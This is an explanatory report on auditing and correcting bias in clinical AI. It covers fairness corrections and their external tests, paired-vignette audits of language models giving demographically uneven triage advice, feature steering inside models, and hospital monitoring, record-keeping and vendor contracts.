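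*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline the heart in MRI scans. Oversampling, which repeats training images from the smaller group, narrowed the gap between ethnic groups on data from the same source as the training data. It didn't narrow the gap on outside data, where the uncorrected model had no significant gap to begin with. Cropping the scans to the heart improved the outlines for both groups on the outside data. Earlier work had traced the bias mainly to differences in areas of the images outside the heart, which cropping removes. This is only one result, but it suggests that a correction aimed at a known cause may transfer better than a generic one.

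Developers could also train on several hospitals' data from the start. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested this with intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. The team trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Knowing the number or share of a group's patients in the added data, or how closely those patients resembled the hospital's own, did not let the team predict whether that group would benefit. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups may be due to chance.

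### A fairness gain that did not recur

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tried to correct a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They weighted the training data to match the racial mix of a target population and added inputs that record which values are missing. They tested this on records of patients with diabetes from 130 American hospitals, then on a public file of Medicare claims.

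| Measure | Diabetes records: before, after | Medicare file: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest racial difference in share flagged | 20.6 points, 12.4 points | 69.3 points, 73.0 points |
| Lowest group's sensitivity divided by the highest | 0.444, 0.291 | 0.656, 0.625 |
| AUC | 0.648, 0.640 | 0.798, 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231, 0.213 | 0.187, 0.183 |

On the diabetes records, the correction made the shares of patients flagged more equal across groups but sensitivity less equal, and the model ranked patients slightly less well. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, improved (lower is better). For comparison, giving every patient a risk of 11%, the proportion who returned, would score 0.099. The corrected model's probabilities were still poor, and calibration varied greatly between racial groups.

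The difference in the share flagged did not shrink on the Medicare file. It grew slightly, which could be chance, so the result shows that the earlier gain did not recur but doesn't clearly show harm. The result is also limited evidence about real hospitals, because the Medicare records are synthetic and Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An trained a new model on them instead of applying the first one. They tested whether the method works on other data, not whether a finished model stays fair when it is moved.

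An earlier version of the manuscript had overstated even the original gain. It claimed that the correction improved both fairness and the model's ability to rank patients, but the researchers could not reproduce that result when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data.

### Few corrections have had an outside test

Of the 16 studies of correction methods that Tseng and colleagues reviewed, four had full external validation, one had partial validation and 11 had none. One of the four assessed surgeons' skills, and another dealt with differences in how laboratories stain tissue. The other two concerned differences between patients, one in outlining skin lesions across skin colours and the other in screening for COVID-19 in richer and poorer countries. None was tested prospectively in a working clinic.

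### A test protocol

Developers should first freeze the correction, including the model, data processing and thresholds, so that nobody adjusts it after seeing the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends testing the locked model in independent settings. If the correction involves recalibrating at each hospital, developers should fix the procedure and the amount of local data in advance, then test the correction on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it.

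The developers choose several hospitals that differ in ways likely to matter, such as their scanners, referral patterns or record systems. Each site should check that it records the outcome in the same way as the others. The developers then run the original and corrected models on the same patients. They report each site separately because if group A is 10 points ahead at one hospital and 10 points behind at another, the average gap is zero.

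The report gives each group's results alongside the gap. This table shows them for the running example, on the assumption that healthy patients' scores are the same at both hospitals.

| Measure | First hospital: before, after | Second hospital: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in A | 59%, 59% | 59%, 59% |
| Sensitivity in B | 38%, 59% | 24%, 47% |
| Gap in sensitivity | 21 points, 0 points | 35 points, 11 points |
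| PPV in A | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| PPV in B | 60%, 35% | 48%, 30% |

Before the test, the hospitals should agree on what would count as failure. They might reject the correction if the gap in sensitivity between groups exceeds five points, if any group's sensitivity falls below what the original model achieved, or if staff would have to answer more than three alerts for each real case. At the second hospital, no group's sensitivity falls below the original model's, but the correction appears to fail on the gap and on the number of alerts, because a PPV of 30% means 3.3 alerts for each real case.

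With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the 11-point gap runs from about 0 to 22 points, so the hospital can't tell whether the true gap exceeds five. With ten times as many patients, the interval would run from 8 to 15, and the correction would clearly fail. The plan should therefore specify whether, after an inconclusive result, the hospital will collect more data or leave the correction unused for the time being.

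If the correction fails, retraining at the new site can help explain why. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* tests a model of prolonged opioid use on the original data, then on an outside database, and then again after retraining on that database. If retraining closes the gap, the original training data probably didn't suit the new hospital. If the gap remains, the auditor should check the local inputs, labels and mix of cases. The retrained model needs its own test on patients whose data weren't used to retrain it.

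## Auditing and correcting language models that advise on patients

A large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes text about a patient and writes an answer. Most of the audits described so far need a score and a recorded outcome, and a language model may have neither. The same model can recommend a scan, judge how soon a patient needs a doctor and draft a letter, so there is no single label to test it against. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so auditors usually cannot use tools such as G-AUDIT and data attribution. The model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each word partly at random.

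A language model is in one respect easier to audit than a risk score that leaves out race. Changing a patient's race can't affect such a score, but a language model processes whatever is in the text, so an auditor can change that one word and see whether the answer changes.

### The paired-vignette audit

In a paired audit, the auditor compares a model's answers to versions of a vignette (a short written case) that differ only in one descriptor, such as race, sex or income, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the names on résumés.

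The auditor first chooses a decision to test and writes the cases, preferably from real records. To make the answers comparable, the auditor has the model fill in fixed fields, such as a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). This format can affect the answers. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) criticises a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health because it forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. An auditor can guard against this by also collecting free-text answers and having clinicians sort them into the same categories without knowing which version of the case each came from.

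Next, the auditor changes only the descriptor. "A 47-year-old male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and "a 47-year-old White male" in another, while a third leaves race out. If the model rates the case 3 without a race, 3 for the White man and 2 for the Black man, the word "Black" lowered the rating. The model may treat an unlabelled patient as belonging to whichever group was most common in its training data, so the version without a race isn't a neutral standard.

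The auditor then runs each version through the model several times, so that one unusual answer doesn't decide the result. The auditor should also test each model separately. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that three Chinese models showed different degrees of bias on the same task.

Finally, the auditor counts how often the answers differ and in which direction. Suppose 60 of 500 cases (12%) get a different triage level when the patient's race changes. If 10% of cases also change when the model gets the same text twice, most of the 12% may be ordinary variation. Ordinary variation should raise and lower urgency about equally often. If the model rates the version with a Black patient as more urgent in 40 of the 60 cases, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The auditor should combine repeated runs of the same case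 before counting, because they are not separate patients.

### When an identical answer would be wrong

Some patient descriptors, such as sex, are medically relevant. A 25-year-old woman with pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, so a model that gave her the same advice as a man could miss an emergency. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of sex bias in emergency triage, excluded 22 of 9,368 cases from its comparisons because complaints such as prostate problems would make no sense if the patient's recorded sex were changed. The remaining cases may still include some in which sex changes the likely diagnosis.

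The relevance of a descriptor can also depend on the question. Fibroids (non-cancerous growths in the womb) are more common in Black women, so race might reasonably affect which diseases a doctor considers. But a model asked whether a patient's notes contain evidence of fibroids should answer from the notes. Similarly, homelessness doesn't change what a chest X-ray shows, but it is a good reason not to discharge someone with medicine that needs a fridge.

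Clinicians should decide before the audit which cases should get the same answer, which should get different answers, and how those answers should differ. The auditor can then look for models that react to an irrelevant descriptor as well as models that ignore a relevant one.

### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a paired audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic, and one version of each case was a control that didn't state the patient's identity.

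UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. A difference that large between otherwise identical cases is hard to justify by need, even though some mental illnesses are more common in these groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

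In a smaller test in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, which patients use directly, 60 vignettes in 16 versions each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for the others. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 7.5, so the test found no significant racial difference but could not rule out a large one. The vignettes stated race only for Black patients, so the test can't separate the effect of the word "Black" from the effect of mentioning any race.

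Statements playing down the symptoms had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included one and in 3.3% when it didn't.

### Unstable answers can look like bias

Young and Matthews tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from the MIMIC-IV records. They changed each patient's sex and first name, and set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which should make answers nearly repeatable. They treated differences in up to 5% of pairs as random variation, and all five models exceeded that limit.

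They also tried removing the patient's name, age and sex from both versions. The table compares the results. A ratio above 1 means the model more often gave the woman the less urgent rating.

| Model | Pairs that differ when sex and name change | Pairs that differ with name, age and sex removed | Woman rated less urgent : man rated less urgent, when sex and name change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
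| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews present removing the patient's name, age and sex as a possible correction, but it also tests their 5% limit. Without these details, both versions of a case should be the same text, so any remaining differences between the answers are ordinary variation. In three of the five models, this variation was about as large as, or larger than, the effect of changing the patient's sex. The comparison is rough, because removing the patient's age may itself make answers less stable. Even so, the share of answer pairs that differ is poor evidence of sex bias in those three models.

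The direction of the differences is more informative. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When the researchers removed the descriptors, DeepSeek's ratio of women to men rated less urgent fell to 1.00, as expected from ordinary variation.

Repeating the same text may not be a strict enough comparison. Gemini's answers changed in only 0.4% of exact repeats but in 18.5% of cases when the researchers replaced the first name with another from the same sex and race. Part of that difference may come from the hosting service, which differed between the main test and the name test. An auditor should still include a trivial edit like this, since a model that is sensitive to any change of wording can look biased.

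DeepSeek would have passed a calibration check, because actual admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at each triage level it assigned. Placing a few more women at a less urgent level barely changes these rates, but each of those women might wait longer.

### Teams of models

Some developers now build teams of language models that discuss a case before giving one answer, hoping that discussion will cancel out individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also cancels out racial bias. They wrote vignettes from 120 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV and used five models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama.

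Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first rated the case alone, then revised their answers twice after reading those of other copies. The same model then combined the five answers into a decision. The researchers tried four arrangements. In one, each copy could read the answers of all the others. In another, it could read those of its two neighbours in a ring, and in a third, only those of the copy before it in a chain. In the fourth, a central copy exchanged answers with the other four.

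Each of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement was run three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average rating across the 120 cases was more urgent for the Black versions than for the White ones, and in the other three the averages were equal.

The average gap for each combination was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. The 60 runs all used the same cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate samples would be, and the researchers present their figures as descriptive, without significance tests. But even before any discussion, when changing the race altered a single model's rating, the model rated the Black version as more urgent between 71% and 90% of the time, depending on the model.

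A paired audit of a single model can therefore detect the racial gap, but an accuracy check would miss it because each model's average error differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions. The models' ratings were typically off by 0.7 to 1 level and tended to be less urgent than those of hospital staff, so a more urgent rating often reduced the error.

Reading the team's discussion of only one version would not reveal the gap either, because the copies can agree unanimously on each version. In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2, and the two that chose level 3 switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers.

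The models' explanations did not help detect racial bias. When the researchers asked two of the models to give reasons, the team's decision differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

A paired audit of one model can detect the bias but can't predict how large the team's gap will be. In the chain arrangement, discussion increased Qwen3's gap from 0.033 to 0.064 but reduced Mistral's from 0.086 to 0.053. The team also needs its own audit because discussion might create a new bias. Qwen3 showed no sex gap when tested alone, but a gap in scan recommendations appeared during discussion in the centralised arrangement. In all ten cases where the gap changed, it moved towards men. The team's final decisions showed no such gap, and ten cases selected because they changed are weak evidence, so this result only justifies further testing.

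### What the direction implies

A more urgent rating can benefit the patient who gets it, but it may also lead to unnecessary tests for that patient and longer waits for others. The result also doesn't show that these models would correct the undertreatment of Black patients in real emergency departments. Young and Matthews cite a study in which Black patients received less urgent ratings than White patients with matched cases. A model that reacts to the word "Black" would not identify which Black patients staff had underrated.

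The result also does not establish that the word "Black" raised the ratings. The word "White" may have lowered them instead, since the Hispanic versions were rated more urgent than the White ones in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian versions in 18. Comparing each version with the one that stated no race would help separate these explanations, but the published gaps are only between each group and White patients.

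### Instructions and missing descriptors

The easiest correction is to tell the model to ignore demographic details. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models in the 2025 audit. Prompting worked less well in the teams of model copies that Wang, Wang and Yang tested. An instruction in the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, and warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

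In EQUITRIAGE, a fairness instruction lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of pairs that differed rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Without repeat runs under the new prompt, it is unclear how much of that increase came from bias and how much from instability.

Removing the descriptor is more reliable if it has no medical relevance and is removed early enough. Wang, Wang and Yang found that hiding race only from the final step did little, because the five copies' ratings already reflected it. Giving every copy a version that omitted race eliminated the gap by definition, and accuracy stayed within 0.04 of a level.

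The researchers prefer a more elaborate correction, which gives each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between the copy that read the Black version and the copy that read the White one ended up 67% to 94% smaller than the original team's, but in the chain, the gap grew in three of the five models. The researchers argue that this method could help when removing the descriptor leaves other clues to race, but they didn't test such cases.

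Real text often contains those clues. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) notes that language, culture or geography can imply a patient's race. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) cites early evidence that models can infer users' identities from how they write. Deleting the word "Black" from a patient's message may therefore leave enough information for the model to treat that patient differently.

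### Finding race inside a language model

If researchers have a model's weights, they can look for the information about race inside it. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard form:

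features = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

reconstructed x = W₂ × features + b₂

Here x is the list of numbers from the layer, and training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any word. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to a recognisable concept.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used autoencoders with about 16,000 features on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and looked for the features that best predicted the patient's recorded race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

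In both models, that feature was active on words such as "African American", on conditions that are more common in Black patients, and on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds. An auditor should check what a feature responds to in medical text, because existing descriptions can be misleading. One feature described as "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements.

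A feature that predicts race may not affect the model's answers, so Ahsan and Wallace also steered the models. They increased the race feature, converted the result back into the layer's numbers and let the model continue. They asked the steered models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature associated with White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

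This is good evidence that the feature can influence a decision. It doesn't measure how biased the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced.

Gender may be easier to locate inside a model than race. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, changed models' internal activations directly, without an autoencoder. They found information about gender concentrated in the middle layers, where they could reliably alter it. Information about race was more spread out, and they could change its effects only to a degree.

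### Removing the race feature

Setting a feature to zero should reduce a bias that depends on it. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this while the models were writing descriptions of fictional patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of those patients who were Black.

| Condition | No correction | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
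| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The researchers then tried more realistic tasks, in which the models judged whether a patient's notes suggested a condition or whether a patient should get pain medication. They compared versions of each case with a Black patient and a White patient, and removed seven race-related features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one.

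This time the removal had no effect in three of the five tests and very little in the other two. In the fibroids test, the odds that the larger model would answer "yes" were about 67% higher for the Black version before the removal and about 58% higher after it. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

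The direction of the bias also varied. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients, so a correction that always favoured the same group would have worsened the bias in one of them.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race is more dispersed and mixed with medical information. Removing more features might then reduce the bias, but it could also remove evidence that the model needs for diagnosis. For now, feature tracing seems more useful for finding associations to investigate than for correcting a clinical model, and a hospital that can only send text to a vendor's model cannot use it.

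Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples. To correct bias, these could be pairs of cases that differ in race but should get the same recommendation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the correction doesn't depend on a prompt. None of these studies compared fine-tuning with prompting or feature removal on the same clinical decisions, so it is unclear whether it would work better.

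The model could also learn any mistakes in the recommendations it trains on, or make its recommendations equal by giving both versions of a case the worse one. It could also learn to ignore a patient's sex when it matters, as it does with abdominal pain. The test cases should therefore include pairs that need different answers, and clinicians should check that the recommendations are correct as well as equal.

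## Running bias checks in a working hospital

UC Davis Health, a Californian health system with two hospitals and 70 clinics, built a model to find patients whom its care managers should contact before their health gets worse. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) describe how they checked the model for bias using BE-FAIR, their nine-step procedure, which runs from choosing the team to monitoring the model after launch.

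The model estimates each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. It has 31 inputs, which the developers chose from 215 candidates in medical records and insurance claims. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more out of 100 and decide with each patient's doctor whether to offer help.

The team included specialists in population health, health equity and information technology. They met "bimonthly" (either twice a month or every two months) for two years. They checked each candidate input for missing data in each group, and asked people who knew the local communities why some patients distrusted the health system. They also asked patients how staff should explain that a computer model had selected them.

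### What the check found

The team compared patients' scores with what happened to them over the following year. Excluding the 22% of patients with a missing score, race, gender or neighbourhood measure left 114,311 patients. The table gives the results for unplanned hospital stays at the threshold of 60. The last two rows use the Healthy Places Index, a Californian measure of local living conditions.

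| Group | Had a hospital stay | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Black | 8.9% | 51% | 10% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35% | 5% | 25% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30% | 4% | 21% |
| Least healthy quarter of areas | 6.9% | 46% | 10% | 26% |
| Healthiest quarter of areas | 3.0% | 27% | 4% | 18% |

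The model's sensitivity was highest for Black patients, and it missed 70% of the Asian American and Pacific Islander patients who went into hospital. But the calibration check showed that Black and Hispanic patients had about 14% higher odds of a hospital stay than White patients with the same score. It also showed that people in the least healthy areas had about 19% higher odds than people in the healthiest areas.

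### Underpredicted and better calibrated

Gupta and colleagues report in their abstract that the model underpredicted hospital stays for Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients, and in their results that it was slightly better calibrated for the same two groups. Both statements can be true, though they seem to conflict, because of how the team trained the model.

The training data contained equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital stay or emergency visit. Developers often balance data this way so that a model doesn't ignore a rare outcome, but the model then predicts risk as if half of all patients had the outcome. If the real rate is 6%, balancing multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.94/0.06, or about 16. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets a score of about 64%.

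Suppose that 10% of the White patients who score 64% go into hospital. With 14% higher odds, 11.2% of Black patients with the same score would. The score is far too high for both groups, but it is slightly better calibrated for Black patients because their actual rate is closer to 64%. It still understates their risk compared with White patients.

The comparison between groups matters more here, because the hospital uses the score to decide whom to contact first. If the hospital lowered all the scores with a single formula, a score of 64% would become 10%, which would be right for the White patients but too low for the Black patients. The apparent advantage in calibration would then disappear.

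### What the team changed

Most of the changes involved the work around the model. The health system trained staff to collect better data from patients with memory problems. Outreach teams began calling at different times of the month because some patients had said they were too busy to answer. Care managers also learned how discrimination can affect a patient's willingness to accept help.

UC Davis Health says in a news article that the team identified the ideal threshold for reducing the underprediction, but Gupta and colleagues say they chose 60 beforehand, based on how many patients the outreach staff could handle, and later kept it. They add that keeping it reduced potential bias for some groups, but they give error rates only at 60, so readers can't tell whether 50 or 70 would have been fairer. A threshold also can't correct the scores themselves. Recalibrating by neighbourhood conditions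 would have addressed the largest of these differences more directly.

Gupta and colleagues counted hospital stays and emergency visits to test the model's predictions, but did not estimate how many of these visits and stays the outreach prevented. BE-FAIR is therefore good evidence that a health system can find a gap in its own model, but it does not show that finding one improves care.

Gupta and colleagues judge that a part-time statistician could do the calculations, even for a model bought from a vendor. Many hospitals would find it harder to afford two years of meetings among senior staff.

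### Records that let an auditor trace a gap

Suppose that in the running example, the model's sensitivity for group B falls from 38% to 24% over a year. During that year, the vendor updates the model, the laboratory replaces a blood test, and the hospital changes the diagnosis codes that define the outcome. Any of these changes could have caused the drop.

If the hospital kept the old version of the model, the auditor can run it on the new patients. If the old version also finds only 24% of the cases, the update did not cause the drop in sensitivity. The auditor can then apply the old outcome definition to the new records. If sensitivity returns to 38%, the hospital has changed what it counts as a case, and the model may be working as before. If neither step explains the drop, a change in the blood test is the next possible cause to check, and the laboratory can run some samples using both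 the old and new methods.

None of this is possible unless the hospital keeps the right records from the start.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version and dates of the training and test data, and the rules for including patients | Check whether a group's share of the data changed |
| Exact definition of the label, with the date of each change | Separate a change in the outcome from a change in how staff record it |
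| Every version of the model, with any local recalibration | Run the old and new versions on the same patients |
| Each threshold, with the date and reason for choosing it | Check whether a gap began when the threshold changed |
| Each score, with the input values the model received at that moment | Reproduce the score even if staff later corrected the record |
| Who saw each alert, what they did, and why they overrode it | Separate the model's errors from differences in response |
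| The care each patient received after an alert | Estimate whether the alert prevented the outcome |
| The patient's recorded group, and when staff entered it | Repeat the audit when missing group data arrive |

Auditors can easily overlook which input values the model had. The current medical record may include information that staff entered after the model produced its score. If results for group B tend to arrive late, an audit that uses the current record will overstate how much information the model had about that group.

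### A simulated audit trail

Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, tested a system of this kind on 1,000 simulated patients. Provenance here means the history of the data and of each decision made with them. The team generated each patient's age, body mass index, gender and whether they had any other illness. They then gave men a lower chance of returning to hospital than otherwise similar women, and trained two models to predict who would return.

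The first was a logistic regression. It identified 71% of the women who returned and 45% of the men who did, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.008). Its log recorded how much each input raised or lowered each patient's score, and showed that the gender input lowered men's scores. Switching the recorded gender changed the decision for 53 of 95 patients near the threshold.

The second model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Alu and colleagues report it as 5.5 percentage points in one place and 7.5 in another. They rightly conclude that a model that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily fairer, but the evidence that the forest was fairer is weak. When they repeated the test on different parts of the data, the two models' confidence intervals overlapped widely. The forest was also less accurate.

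The team varied the strength of the planted effect and reported that the audit detected it every time. But the regression always learned a stronger effect than the one planted, by 0.28 to 0.43 on the model's scale. For example, it learned −0.44 when the planted value was −0.10. A model trained on similar data with no planted effect might therefore also have learned one, and the audit would have raised a false alarm. The team did not report testing this case.

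A more basic difficulty is that the log can be used to tell whether a model uses gender, but not whether the difference between men and women is a medical fact or a fault in the records. Alu and colleagues wrote the rule that men in their invented world return to hospital less often, so they knew that a model giving men lower scores was predicting correctly.

A simulation also can't show whether a hospital would keep such logs for years or anyone would act on them. The test had no missing data, late results, software updates or staff overrides, which are the main reasons for keeping an audit trail.

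### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in patients, records or care that makes a model less accurate over time. If the change reaches one group first, the model can become less accurate for that group than for others. For example, if the clinics that mostly serve group B switch to a new blood test a year before the others, the model's scores may become wrong only for group B.

Alu and colleagues suggest recalculating the error rates every week or every 1,000 predictions. For most groups, that is too often to be useful. At UC Davis Health, 1,000 typical patients would include about 54 Black patients, and only about five of them would have a hospital stay within the year. In the running example, even a full year's 127 cases in group B are too few to reliably detect a gap in sensitivity smaller than about 17 points.

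Hospitals can get an earlier warning from figures that don't depend on the outcome, such as the share of each group flagged, the average score, and the share of inputs missing. The model normally flags 8% of group B. If the hospital sees 250 of these patients in three months, it should expect about 20 flags, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 12 and 28. If the number drops to five, someone should investigate straight away. A change in these figures doesn't prove that the model has become biased, because the patients may have changed.

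*Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye care, recommends watching for changes in patients, calibration, equipment and how staff use it. A hospital could also require a new comparison between groups whenever it replaces a scanner, changes a laboratory method or installs a software update.

### When staff respond unevenly

A model can perform equally well in two groups and still lead to unequal care. Suppose a correction has brought sensitivity to 59% in both groups, but staff act on 60% of the flags for ill patients in A and 45% of those in B. The share of ill patients who get a response is then 35% in A and 27% in B, a gap that an audit of the scores alone would miss.

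The New York study of 2.8 million alerts found only small differences in response after adjusting for the alert and the clinician, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff respond unevenly. It can check by logging overrides. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* recommends reviewing override rates by race, ethnicity, gender, age and language. It bases this on research into doctors' implicit bias, not on measured override rates.

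Raw override rates can mislead when a model's flags are more accurate for one patient group than another. If 60% of flags are correct for group A but only 35% for group B, good clinicians will override a larger share of group B's flags. A better comparison is the share of flags that staff overrode in each group among patients who turned out to be ill.

### When the model changes its own data

If a model works, staff who act on its predictions prevent some of the predicted outcomes, which changes the data developers later use to test or retrain it. In the running example, suppose treatment prevents half of the cases among flagged patients in group A but only a quarter among those in group B, because staff have more trouble reaching patients in group B.

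| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 0.6 | 200 | 80 |
| Would have the outcome without treatment | 120 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Have the outcome after treatment | 60 (30%) | 36 (45%) |

The scores were right, but the outreach was unequal. An auditor who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the scores were too high for everyone and understated B's risk relative to A's. If developers retrained the model on these records with group as an input, it would score the same patients at 0.30 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the hospital would flag none of them, and they would lose the treatment that had been protecting them.

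The same process could have contributed to the gap at UC Davis Health. If care managers were already using the scores during the follow-up year, and their calls helped White patients more than Black patients, Black patients would have had more hospital stays than White patients with the same score, even if the model had been equally accurate for both.

Feedback can also exaggerate a group's risk. If a flag prompts a test, the hospital will diagnose more of the mild cases among flagged patients than among the rest. Groups that the model flags often will then appear sicker in the next set of training data, relative to groups that it seldom flags.

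The hospital can separate the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should have nearly the same risk, so a sharp difference in their outcomes probably comes from the flag. Repeating the comparison for each group would show whom the programme helps, but it requires many patients near the threshold. Developers can also set aside data from before the launch, but these data become less relevant as care changes.

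### Models the hospital didn't build

UC Davis Health built its own model, so it could choose the inputs and label. Many hospitals rely at least partly on models they bought. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 national survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 68% had models from other companies, and 55% had some they had developed themselves.

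Besides being unable to retrain a bought model, a hospital may not be able to find out what changed in an update. The best time to deal with this is before signing the contract. Runquist provides sample contract clauses for American health systems. The most useful terms for tracing a bias would give the hospital:

- the definition of the label and a list of the inputs
- the vendor's results for each patient group, with the number of patients
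- the right to export every score and the inputs behind it
- notice before each update, with time to run both versions on the same patients
- control over the threshold

A large health system may be able to insist on these terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and too few patients for a useful audit. American critical access hospitals, which are mostly rural, have at most 25 beds. If one had 1,000 stays a year and patients deteriorated as often as in Stanford's test, it would see about 24 cases a year across all its patient groups, too few to compare the groups reliably.

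Small hospitals could pool their data or ask the vendor for an audit that covers many similar hospitals. Pooling can hide a gap at a single site, so each hospital should still track the share of its own patients that the model flags. Runquist also proposes a tiered approach with fewer requirements for small and safety-net hospitals.

### How many hospitals check

The most recent national figures on bias checks come from a 2024 survey analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). These figures are percentages of the hospitals that used predictive AI, which made up 71% of all hospitals in 2024.

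| Checked their predictive models for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few models | 29% | 17% |
| Any models | 73% | 74% |

The share of hospitals that checked any models for bias hardly changed, but those that did were checking more of their models. In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked for bias, even though the survey had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

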